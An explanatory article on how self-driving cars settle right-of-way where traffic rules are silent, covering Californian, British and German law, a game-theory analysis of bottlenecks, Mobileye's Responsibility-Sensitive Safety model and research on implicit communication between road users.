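# How self-driving cars settle right-of-way when traffic rules do not

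## Where traffic rules do not settle who goes first

Right-of-way is one road user's claim to go before another. Signs, signals and priority rules settle it most of the time. Drivers settle the rest among themselves, usually within seconds, by watching how the other car moves. A self-driving car has to do the same through its automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions with no human ready to take over. The system encounters these situations all day on city streets, including in robotaxis, which are ride-hailing cars with nobody at the wheel.

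Traffic law often does not settle who goes first, or settles it in a way that the drivers on the spot cannot use. Developers and researchers all start from this problem but disagree about how a self-driving car should handle these encounters. Some think a formal safety rule and a cautious default are enough. Others treat driving as a social exchange. Still others want the car to predict how other drivers will react to it, to learn from recordings of human driving, or to rely on signals, shared protocols and remote staff.

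### Two cars and one gap

Cars parked along both curbs of a two-way residential street without lane markings can leave a stretch wide enough for only one car. A stretch that only one vehicle can pass at a time is called a bottleneck. When two cars approach the bottleneck from opposite ends, one driver has to stop before entering it.

Three sections of the California Vehicle Code apply when two oncoming cars meet on a street too narrow for them to pass. Section 21650 requires drivers to keep to the right half of the road, but its exceptions include roads that are not wide enough, so both drivers may lawfully use the middle. Section 21660 (2023) requires each driver to give the other at least half of the road "whenever possible", which it is not here. Section 21661 gives one driver priority, but only on hills, where the driver going down must yield to the one going up and, if necessary, back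 up to a place where both cars fit. On a flat street, none of the three sections determines who goes first.

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* has a similar provision for Britain's single-track roads, which are built for one vehicle. Drivers should pull into a passing place on their left or wait opposite one on their right, give way to traffic coming uphill whenever they can, and reverse if necessary. Rule 163, in the Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, fits the residential street better. Under this rule, drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked vehicles on their own side. This settles who goes first when cars are parked on only one side, but when they are parked on both, each driver should give way to the other.

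Read literally, German law has the same flaw. Under § 6 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the national road traffic regulations, anyone who wants to pass to the left of a narrowing, an obstacle or a stopped vehicle must first let oncoming vehicles through. Both drivers on the example street want to do that. The German Road Safety Council (DVR) gives a working rule for this case in *Es kann so einfach sein* (2021), under which whoever reaches a two-sided narrowing second has to wait. The council concedes that in a long bottleneck it can be unclear who arrived second, so both drivers believe they have priority, and that the judgment is just as hard when two cars reach a short one at nearly the same moment.

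Where no more specific rule applies, § 1 of the StVO still requires everyone on the road to exercise constant caution and mutual consideration, and to obstruct others no more than circumstances make unavoidable. This duty binds both drivers equally. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be in danger, § 3 also requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see. If both drivers comply, they will stop before they collide, but neither rule determines who should then go first.

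### Junctions, parking lots and curbs

Some countries do have a rule for two cars that reach an unmarked junction together. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver approaching a junction yields to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road. If two enter at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, unless one road ends at the junction, in which case the driver on that road yields. The driver on the left also yields to the one on the right at a junction with stop signs on every approach. Where the signals are dark, drivers must stop and may then proceed with caution when it is safe, in the same order as at an unmarked junction. In Germany, § 8 of the StVO also requires drivers to yield to traffic from the right.

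Britain has no default order of priority when traffic signals fail. Under rule 176 of the Highway Code, drivers treat a junction with dead signals as an unmarked one and proceed with great care. Under rule 146, they should look out for unmarked junctions, "where nobody has priority". A power cut in London therefore leaves drivers without the order of precedence they would have in Los Angeles.

Even at an American four-way stop, the rules can leave it unclear who goes first. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code gives priority to a vehicle that has entered the junction, but the California DMV's *Laws and Rules of the Road* (2020), a chapter of the state's driver handbook, gives it to the vehicle that arrives first. A driver who stops first and then hesitates has priority under the handbook but may have to yield under the statute if another car enters first. If four cars stop at the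 same time, each has another car on its right, so the rule of yielding to the right makes all four wait.

Parking lots mostly fall outside the rules of the road. Under section 21001 (2020), California's rules apply only on highways, which include ordinary public streets, unless a provision refers specifically to another place. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rules of the Road* contain a nearly identical clause. Section 21107.8 (2020) allows a California city to extend a few provisions to private lots that are open to the public. According to a legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1155* (2009), these provisions cover the basic speed law, reckless driving, speed contests and exhibitions of speed. None of them determines who goes first when two drivers meet at the end of an aisle.

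The last common case is a pedestrian standing at the curb, away from any crossing. Under section 21950, Californian drivers must yield to a pedestrian who is crossing in a marked or unmarked crosswalk. Under section 21954, a pedestrian on the roadway anywhere else must yield to vehicles near enough to be an immediate hazard, though the driver still owes due care. Neither rule describes someone who is still on the curb. The DMV's handbook goes further than the statute and says that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross and that drivers should yield. In Britain, drivers should give way to people waiting to cross at a zebra crossing or at the mouth of a side road into which the driver is turning, but this duty does not apply halfway along a block.

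### How the rules fail

The rules fail to settle these cases for different reasons, and the reason matters for anyone writing software. On the flat Californian street, in the private parking lot and at the British junction with dark signals, no rule gives either driver priority. Rule 163 and § 6 have the same effect on a street with cars parked on both sides, because they give both drivers the same instruction. More precise sensors do not help here, because there is nothing they could measure that would decide who goes first.

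At the American junction, the rule is clear but depends on a fact that drivers cannot judge reliably. Left yields to right if the two cars enter "at the same time", but section 21800 does not define how close in time that means. One municipal code, in its section on *Vehicles Approaching or Entering Intersections when the Official Traffic-Control Signal Is Inoperable*, widens the condition to "approximately the same time", which is more realistic but still leaves the boundary unclear. Two drivers a fraction of a second apart can each honestly conclude that they were first. An automated driving system could time its own arrival at the stop line far more precisely than a person can, but this would not settle who goes first, because the other driver still relies on a human estimate.

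People do not always follow traffic rules. British drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, and should never take a flash as an invitation to go. German rules also reserve the flash for other purposes. Yet the German legal publisher Haufe reports a ruling by the appeal court in Hamm on whether a driver with priority had given it up by slowing sharply and flashing the headlights, a common way of telling someone to go ahead. California's rule on crossing away from crosswalks may be another example. According to the San Diego Police Department's training bulletin *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022), officers may no longer stop a pedestrian for specified infractions unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. Pedestrians must still yield, but one who steps out in front of a distant car now risks very little from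 the police. Neither source measures how often people break these rules, but both imply that software which assumes full compliance will sometimes predict the wrong thing.

### A duty to yield, seldom a right to go

Legal texts mostly express right-of-way as one driver's duty to yield, although in everyday speech the other driver "has" the right-of-way. All the Californian sections above take the form "the driver of X shall yield". Driving instructors teach it the same way. IUP's *Right of Way-Yield Exercises*, a worksheet for parents of teenage drivers, reduces the subject to who yields to whom: last yields to first, left to right, and turning traffic to oncoming traffic. The British Highway Code gives no one a right of way in any situation; its rules are advice on when to let others go first. Many of them, including rule 163, are not binding on their own. The Code's *Introduction* explains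 that breaking a "MUST" rule is a criminal offence, while a court may consider a breach of a "should" rule when deciding liability.

Section 21804 of the California Vehicle Code (2021) comes closest to giving drivers a right to go. A driver leaving a driveway or an alley must yield to traffic close enough to be a hazard. The driver then "may proceed", but even this permission gets its force from the duty of other approaching drivers to yield.

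A driver with priority may also have to give it up. California teaches learner drivers never to assume that others will yield, and to give up their own right-of-way when that helps prevent a collision. Under § 11 of the StVO, a driver with priority must forgo it when the traffic situation requires, but the other driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. The court in Hamm held that such an understanding requires the driver with priority to give it up unmistakably, and that the slightest doubt counts against the driver who was supposed to wait. Slowing sharply and flashing the headlights was not enough.

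German law also requires drivers who must wait to show this in good time by how they drive, in particular by keeping to a moderate speed (§ 8). Engineers use the term implicit communication for showing intent (what a road user is about to do) through movement.

If the driver who must yield waits and the driver with priority also waits, nobody moves, and nobody has broken a priority rule. Some rules weakly discourage such delays. Germany bans driving so slowly, without good reason, that one impedes the flow of traffic, and British advice is not to hold up a long queue. Neither settles which of two cars facing each other at a gap should start.

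### What the driving software does

Driving software usually splits the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses data from cameras and other sensors to list what is around the car, including each object's type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed, and the whole cycle repeats many times a second. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this general kind, tested on a full-size shuttle bus. The software compares each road user's expected path with the bus's and keeps only the road users whose paths overlap with it in time. In the paper's illustration, it keeps an oncoming car, a cyclist and one pedestrian, and drops a pedestrian walking away from the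 road. It then assigns right-of-way based on each road user's type and position, treating some precedence as absolute and some as relative, and the planner uses these assignments.

At a bottleneck, it is hard for a self-driving car to predict what the oncoming driver will do before planning its own move, because the driver's choice depends on what the car does. A priority rule avoids this problem by letting the software assume that one side will wait. Without a rule, the software has to choose while the other driver is also choosing.

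### The game of chicken

Game theorists usually model this as the game of chicken, in which each of two players would rather go first but both going is the worst outcome. Suppose at the example gap a car that goes while the other waits loses no time, and the one that waits loses 5 seconds. If both wait, each loses 10 seconds. If both go, they crash, which is as bad for each as losing 1,000 seconds.

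| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This car goes | 1,000 each | This car 0, other car 5 |
| This car waits | This car 5, other car 0 | 10 each |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver gains by changing their choice alone. In one, this car goes and the other waits. This car would raise its loss from 0 to 10 by waiting, and the other would raise its loss from 5 to 1,000 by going. The outcome in which the other car goes and this one waits is stable for the same reasons. Both waiting is not stable, because either car could cut its loss from 10 to 0 by going. The two equilibria favor different drivers, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

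Suppose, then, that the two cars are identical and have no way to tell themselves apart, as might happen with two copies of the same software. Each can only go with some probability *p*. Going costs 1,000*p* seconds on average. Waiting costs 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 10 − 5*p*. A car will mix the two choices only if they cost the same, so

1,000*p* = 10 − 5*p*, and *p* = 10/1005, or about 1%.

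Both cars then wait in about 98% of encounters. In nearly all of the rest, exactly one goes, and about one encounter in 10,100 ends in a crash. The average loss is 9.95 seconds per car, hardly better than a guaranteed standoff, in which every vehicle waits for another and none moves. If the order were decided by a coin toss that both cars could see, the average loss would be 2.5 seconds.

Penalizing a crash more heavily makes the standoff more likely. A penalty of 1,000 seconds is less than 17 minutes, which is far too low for a real collision. At 100,000 seconds, each car goes about once in 10,000 encounters. Guiding the cars only by a formal definition of safe distance has a similar effect, because the definition can rule out a crash but still lets both cars wait for each other.

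A priority rule helps two drivers agree on who goes first. On a hill in California, both drivers can see the slope and know that the lower car goes first, so they reach one of the two stable outcomes, with a total delay of 5 seconds. Any other fact would work too, as long as both drivers can see it and interpret it the same way. When cars are parked on both sides of the road, however, Rule 163 requires both drivers to give way. If both obey, they both wait, which is the outcome in the bottom right corner of the table.

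Real drivers watch the other car as they approach instead of each making one blind choice, and the table shows how much a small movement can matter. Going is the better choice only if the chance that the other car also goes is below 10/1005, so a driver needs to be a little over 99% sure that the other will wait. At 98% sure, going loses 20 seconds on average and waiting loses 9.9, so the driver should wait. If the oncoming car then brakes early and tucks in behind the last parked car, and that raises the driver's confidence to 99.5%, going loses 5 seconds on average and waiting loses almost 10, so the driver should now go, although no rule has changed and nobody has signaled.

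## The view that a formal safety rule and a cautious default suffice

At the example gap, going makes sense only if the driver is more than 99% sure that the oncoming car will wait. Software that predicts what other drivers will do this reliably is hard to build, and it is even harder to prove that it works. On one view, a self-driving car can do without such software if it has a formal rule that stops it from ever causing a collision and yields by default whenever it is unclear who goes first.

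Supporters of this view argue that a car's sensors can measure another car's position and speed but not its driver's intent. If the car always keeps enough room to stop, a wrong guess about intent delays it by a few seconds but hurts nobody. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, considers predicting human behavior unwieldy and wants its planner to ensure safety without it. The company aims for a planner that never causes an accident. Yielding when in doubt also suits the law, which consists mostly of duties to yield, so a car that gives way too often rarely breaches them.

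A formal rule also reduces the need for road testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human driving causes one fatal accident per million hours, and they expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof about the planner's rule does not require this driving, although the paper still calls for about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate the sensors.

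The formal rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of tort law's duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Intel (2019), which then owned Mobileye, argued that this duty is nearly impossible to enforce on human drivers, because finding a breach requires analyzing the traffic situation in detail. If a car records distances and speeds, an investigator can recompute whether it complied with RSS at every moment before a crash. A court would still have to decide whether compliance amounted to reasonable care, but the developer would have a definite rule to defend.

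### How RSS works

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalizes five common-sense driving rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. They should treat right-of-way as given rather than taken, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

In the simplest case, one car follows another. The rear car must keep a safe longitudinal distance, which is enough to stop in even if the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car responds as badly as the model allows. In this worst case, the rear car speeds up at a rate *a* throughout its response time *ρ* and then brakes at only a moderate rate *b*. The front car brakes at *B*, the hardest braking that the model assumes. If the rear car's speed is *v* and the front car's is *w*, the safe distance is

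*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both cars are doing 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car then needs 39.75 m to stop and the front car about 14.1 m, so the safe distance is about 25.7 m.

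A similar formula gives a safe lateral distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so cars can drive side by side if they keep a safe lateral distance. Once the situation becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything within the assumed acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the situation is no longer dangerous.

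The proof is by induction. A car that obeys the rule sets off only when the situation is safe. If the situation later turns dangerous, the distance was still long enough a moment earlier for the proper response to work, so the car either gets back to a safe distance or stops in time. The same reasoning applies each time the situation turns dangerous again. With several cars nearby, the software computes its response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. If every road user complied, there would be no collisions. If two cars collide, RSS assigns responsibility to the one that failed to respond properly.

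At junctions, the rule also uses route priority. When two routes cross and one has priority, a car on the other route must be able to stop before entering the shared area. As long as it can, the car with priority may drive normally. If neither route has priority but one car is clearly nearer to the shared area, that car counts as in front, and the other must be able to stop behind it. If neither route has priority, as at a British junction with dead signals, and neither car is clearly nearer, both must brake.

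RSS does not entitle a car with priority to drive into someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that has a green light while another car, facing a red one, is stuck in the middle of the junction. The car with the green light must brake if it has room to. This is what they mean by "right of way is given, not taken". *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel paper, gives the same answer when the other driver is running the red light. The principle makes clear when a car must give up its priority, but it does not help a car without priority recognize that another driver has given way.

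RSS also does not work out which route has priority, which has to come from signs, signals and the type of road. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" suggests giving pedestrians priority on a typical residential street and cars priority on roads with a sidewalk where nobody expects people to step out. On the residential street, it assumes a standing pedestrian might set off in any direction and, with sample values, calculates that a car must be able to stop outside a 50 cm radius around the pedestrian.

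A parking lot has no routes, so RSS compares the paths each car could take if it braked with those it could take if it continued. If only one car can avoid a collision by braking while the other continues, that car brakes and the other continues. Otherwise both brake. Once both have stopped too close together, each may only drive away from the other.

### The gap at 14.5 meters

On the street with cars parked on both sides, the two cars are driving toward each other, so the distance has to cover both cars' stopping distances. With speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, and writing *u*₁ = *v*₁ + *aρ* and *u*₂ = *v*₂ + *aρ* for the speeds they could reach during the response time, RSS requires

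*d* = ½(*v*₁ + *u*₁)*ρ* + *u*₁²/(2*b*₁) + ½(*v*₂ + *u*₂)*ρ* + *u*₂²/(2*b*₂).

The braking rates *b*₁ and *b*₂ can differ, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Here both drivers may lawfully use the middle, so one rate serves for both. Suppose each car is travelling at 5 m/s (about 11 mph), accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, and then brakes at 4 m/s². Each could reach 6 m/s, covering 2.75 m while it responds and another 4.5 m while it brakes. The total is 7.25 m per car, so the safe distance between them is 14.5 m.

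Suppose both cars enter the bottleneck and come within 14.5 m of each other. If each holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², they stop 3.25 m apart. The formula requires only 0.75 m between two stationary cars, so either could creep forward a little. Once they are closer than that, neither may move except to back away. RSS does not specify which car should back away, and both still comply if neither does.

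Two cars that yield when in doubt would each stop at their own end of the bottleneck and wait for the other. Neither would ever be in a dangerous situation, but neither would get through. The theorem rules out collisions without guaranteeing progress, so even a permanently parked car would satisfy it. Mobileye invites outsiders to name any scenario that a car running RSS could not handle, and this standoff qualifies if handling a scenario includes getting through it.

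Where a priority rule exists, RSS can use it. On a Californian hill, for example, it can treat the route of the car heading uphill as having priority. On a flat street, RSS has no such rule to use.

### Google's car at the four-way stop

The best-known failure of this kind is older than RSS. *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015), in the New York Times, describes a 2009 test in which a Google self-driving car could not get through a four-way stop. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they "kept inching forward, looking for the advantage", according to the passage quoted in The Week.

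The car was applying a clear rule that depends on other drivers stopping. People often only slow down, so that condition was never met. Waiting was safe at every moment, but the car still failed at its task. Donald Norman of the University of California, San Diego, concluded more generally in MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015) that "the car is too safe".

ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* reports that Google's remedy was to have the car inch forward and look for an opening. By late 2025 the complaints had changed. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a robotaxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, leaving a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Standoffs still happen, and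 Carscoops describes three Waymo cars stuck on a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee came to clear them.

### Which assumptions about others are reasonable

The main dispute about RSS is over the numbers used in its formulas. In one example of a car following another, the safe distance is 25.7 m if the software assumes the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The distance falls to 21 m if it assumes 6 m/s², and rises to 39.75 m if it assumes the front car could stop instantly. Weast describes a similar extreme, in which a car assumes that every vehicle it follows has a race car's brakes. It would keep very long gaps, hold up traffic and annoy other drivers.

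Extreme assumptions cause more trouble with oncoming traffic. If the other driver might brake at only 2 m/s², the safe distance grows from 14.5 m to 19 m. If that driver might not brake at all, no distance is safe, because the oncoming car could still hit the self-driving car after it had stopped. Software built on that assumption would never enter a bottleneck with another car in sight. Mobileye makes the same point with a similar street, a residential road with parked cars on both sides. A child on a very fast electric bike might shoot out at any moment, so the "safest" car would drive more slowly than any human does and block the road.

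Milder assumptions let the car move, but then the guarantee doesn't cover some collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds and there may be an accident. The car that kept 21 m based on an assumed maximum of 6 m/s² could run into a car that brakes at 8 m/s², unless the rear car brakes harder than the 4 m/s² in the formula. Under RSS, the front car would be to blame for that collision. The promise never to cause an accident is therefore strong partly because of how RSS defines causing one, and passengers may care more about whether they crash. The fifth rule helps somewhat by requiring the car to avoid a collision where it can.

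Both sides agree that someone has to choose the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do it, and Mobileye compares the task to setting a speed limit, which already sets how much risk is acceptable. Weast would also let the values vary by country, because a safe distance in Germany may differ from one in Italy. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the provider to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. It does not rely on the formal rule alone, since it also requires the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do.

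*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper that introduced RSS, rejects the interpretation that a careful driver must never affect anyone else, because a car that waits for a gap big enough to disturb nobody would block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, turned this passage into a sixth rule when they translated RSS into a formal logic of obligations. The rule says that a driver changing lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap. This permission works for lane changes because the car behind can slow down and let the other in, but in a bottleneck the oncoming car has to stay out altogether.

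Critics have tried to measure how much the caution slows traffic. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving*, simulated a four-way junction without signals at which every vehicle was automated. Under their RSS strategy, the average delay was 20 seconds at 200 vehicles per lane per hour. From 400 vehicles upward, throughput stopped rising, which means the junction was blocked. A strategy that assigned right-of-way between pairs of cars by radio did not become congested until 400 vehicles, and one that optimized the order of all the cars did not become congested until 600. They also point out that the RSS strategy cannot resolve a deadlock in which four cars are equally far from the junction.

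These figures probably overstate the disadvantage of RSS itself. The simulated strategy let only one vehicle into the junction at a time because the cars did not know each other's intentions. The 2017 paper requires a car that does not know another's route to allow for every possible one, but it lets two cars go together if their possible paths stay apart. The other two strategies also benefited from communication between vehicles, which a robotaxi among human drivers does not have. The deadlock would remain even without these differences.

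*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) derives a Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) condition for a car crossing another's path and tests it in simulation. No run that started within the condition ended in a collision. Of the starting situations that violated it, 90% proved unsafe and the rest were false alarms, which is a good result for a rule meant to exclude every possible crash. The result does not show how often the rule would make a car brake for someone who was going to yield anyway.

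Some planners cap the probability of a collision instead of planning for the worst case. They can still freeze or crash if their probability estimates are wrong. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), a study of robot navigation, reports that planners that underestimate the risk break their safety limits, while those that overestimate it can bring the robot to a halt, known as the freezing robot problem.

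### What has become of RSS since 2017

RSS has spread beyond Mobileye's own cars. A Chinese industry standard adopted its definitions in 2019, and Mobileye says RSS contributed to several international standards. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver assistance, where the software brakes for a human driver. The paper assumes that the method would fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, and estimates from this assumption, not from measurements, that it would eliminate at least 99% of the accidents.

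*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of the rule's logical foundations, makes explicit that the safety proof also assumes responsible behavior from the other vehicles. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the software cannot keep its distance from the car in front if the sensors miss it, however sound the formula is. The claim that the car is safe whatever others intend therefore holds only for road users it has detected.

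Test engineers also use RSS to sort crashes by who was at fault. When a search through simulated traffic finds a collision, the developer wants to know whether the driving system could have done better. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) assigns responsibility to whichever party failed to make the proper response. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for dangerous test scenarios that a car could physically get through safely but that the driving software under test does not. The standard RSS distances are too large for this purpose, so it substitutes a version based on the vehicles' physical limits.

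Other recent work changes RSS's parameters. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting how nearby vehicles will move, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their recorded trajectories instead of fixing them in advance, partly to make RSS less conservative. It also uses different settings for highways and cities. Limits learned this way are closer to how people drive, but they no longer bound the worst that a driver could do, so the original guarantee weakens. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to assess services in which cars leave some of their computing to machines elsewhere. If offloading raised one car's response time at the gap from 0.5 to 1 second, the safe distance given by the formula would grow from 14.5 m to about 19.4 m.

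### A planner that negotiates inside the limits

Defenders of RSS respond to the standoff problem by saying that RSS was designed to leave the decision of who goes to a separate planner, and to overrule that planner only when a situation becomes dangerous. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the safety constraints are for extreme cases, and the car should hardly ever need them on a comfortable ride.

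*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes an earlier planner of this type by the same three authors. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. If the penalty for a crash is too small, the software may learn to accept a few crashes in exchange for more successful maneuvers. If the penalty is large enough to prevent that, the rare crashes make the training signal so noisy that learning breaks down. The planner therefore handles safety outside the learned part. The learned part chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and a label for each nearby car, such as "give way" or "take way". A second part, which is not learned, then searches for the smoothest path that fits these choices, under hard constraints that keep the car clear of the others. With "take way", the car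 aims to reach the point where the paths cross at least half a second before the other car, and with "give way" at least half a second after it.

The researchers tested this on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and many want to cross to the other. If the planner can't change lanes yet, it can "push" by moving onto the lane marking and waiting for a reaction. It learned first from recordings of human drivers and then in a simulator, where two groups of software drivers took turns learning against each other. The experiment relied on proprietary software and data, and the paper presents it as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

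At the example gap, such a planner might label the oncoming car "take way" and enter at 5 m/s. If the other driver pulls in behind the parked cars, the self-driving car has enough room to the side to drive through. If the other driver keeps coming, the self-driving car has to brake once they are within 14.5 m, and one of them may have to reverse. A wrong guess wastes perhaps half a minute, so trying is much easier to justify. This is the most convincing part of the defenders' reply, because the planner can misjudge people without anyone getting hurt.

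The reply leaves the planner to decide who goes first, with no help from the proof. To do that, the planner has to know how people drive, which the formal rule was supposed to make unnecessary, at least for safety. Mobileye's *Driving Policy* accepts this. It calls for a car that has human negotiating skills while guaranteeing safety, and notes that drivers in Massachusetts and California negotiate differently under identical rules. Mobileye's own approach therefore keeps the formal rule but not the cautious default. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that at the CES trade show that year the company still presented RSS as its protection against planning errors that come from misreading other people's intentions.

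Since then Mobileye has put more effort into negotiation. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a plan that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, a co-author of RSS, presented to investors in January. He called autonomous driving "a decision-making problem in a social environment". The company trains software in large simulations of many interacting road users, to learn how one car's action changes what the others do. In the car, a fast layer handles steering, braking and immediate safety dozens of times a second. A slower layer interprets the scene and can shift the planner's priorities, for example toward yielding or away from overtaking. The first large test on public roads may come with the robotaxi service that Mobileye plans to run itself in an American city from 2027, starting with about 100 cars, according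 to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

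## The view that driving is a social exchange

Shashua's description of autonomous driving as a decision-making problem in a social environment is close to a view that a small group of interaction researchers has held since at least 2017. They film traffic and study it much as others study conversation. They hold that people take every movement of a car as an offer, a claim or a refusal, whether or not anyone intended it that way. If a car slows before a bottleneck, the oncoming driver sees an offer of the gap, and if it holds its speed, a claim to it. People also interpret a stop, so a car that stops when in doubt is still taking part in the exchange, and everyone around it has to work out what it will do next.

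Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at the universities of Stockholm and Copenhagen, has developed this argument with Eric Laurier, Mathias Broth of Linköping University and Erik Vinkhuyzen of King's College London. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist, has written with Vinkhuyzen about making self-driving cars socially acceptable, and Hannah Pelikan, also at Linköping, films driverless shuttle buses. Their case starts from evidence about people, because a self-driving car's stop can mislead other road users only if they are used to stops that mean something.

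### What counts as an interaction

In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) propose a common vocabulary for this research. They define a "space-sharing conflict" as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same spot at the same time in the near future. An interaction is a situation in which such a conflict appears to influence the behavior of at least two of them. Earlier researchers who studied traffic conflicts looked for a collision course. Two drivers who both slow down well before the example gap are never on a collision course, but they have a space-sharing conflict until one of them goes through or clearly decides to wait.

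An interaction requires both road users to adapt. If a pedestrian waits at the curb while a car passes at constant speed and its driver pays no attention, only the pedestrian has adapted, so this is not an interaction. If the driver saw the pedestrian and then looked away to show that the car would not yield, it arguably is an interaction. An outside observer often cannot tell these cases apart. Markkula and colleagues accept this ambiguity because road users cannot see each other's intentions either and have to act on the same uncertain evidence.

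The same paper precisely defines the two kinds of communication. Implicit communication is behavior that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also interpret as a signal or a request. Explicit communication can be interpreted in the same way but does not affect the road user's own movement or perception. Early braking is implicit because it slows the car as well as showing intent, while a wave is explicit. Neither definition requires that anyone meant to communicate. A self-driving car has fewer ways to communicate implicitly than a human driver, whose head turns toward whatever the driver is looking at. The car's sensors usually do not point visibly at anything, so it can communicate implicitly only through the way it moves.

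The idea that a movement can be an offer or a claim comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin observed that people do things by speaking, such as promising or requesting. Markkula and colleagues recount that Portouli, Nathanael and Marmaras applied this to drivers in 2014. A driver who follows closely is asking the one in front to speed up, and one who slows down may be promising to let someone else go first. In the field studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, drivers used the same signal, flashing their headlights, both to insist on going first and to give way.

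### How drivers settle a bottleneck

*Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (2022) covers a street almost exactly like the example, a bottleneck narrowed on both sides where no rule gives either driver priority. It divides drivers' behavior into offensive strategies (speeding up or holding speed) and defensive ones (slowing down or stopping). It cites a 2019 study by Michael Rettenmaier and colleagues in which drivers who arrived and went first behaved offensively, while those who arrived and went second tended to behave defensively. This matches the German Road Safety Council's working rule that the second to arrive waits. Jonas Imbsweiler found in 2019 that drivers mostly combine two signals, such as slowing down and then stopping.

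The game of chicken suggests why one signal may not be enough. With the losses assumed earlier, a driver should go only if the odds that the other will wait are better than 99.5 to 1. A driver who starts at even odds therefore needs evidence about 100 times as likely from someone who will wait as from someone who will go. Suppose that slowing early and tucking in behind a parked car are each ten times as likely from a driver who will wait as from one who will go. If the two cues are independent, together they are just enough. Slowing and then stopping are not independent, since a driver has to slow down to stop, so stopping adds less evidence.

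The 2022 paper criticizes both 2019 studies for not covering sideways movement. Rettenmaier's group in Munich later studied the encounter from the automated car's side. *Communication via motion* examines whether such a car can negotiate a bottleneck through its movements, given that its passenger no longer takes part in the driving. *The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) compares implicit and explicit ways for an automated car to communicate at a bottleneck. Miller and Kraus, who study drivers' responses to other vehicles, leave out explicit signals because drivers today communicate mainly by movement.

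The evidence on what sideways movement means to pedestrians is clearer. In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021), an online experiment, it worked better for the vehicle to move toward the pedestrian when yielding and away when continuing than to do the reverse. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, a review of 15 recent studies, Lee and Domeyer report that human drivers move the same way. Drivers did so in an experiment by Yang and colleagues that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator.

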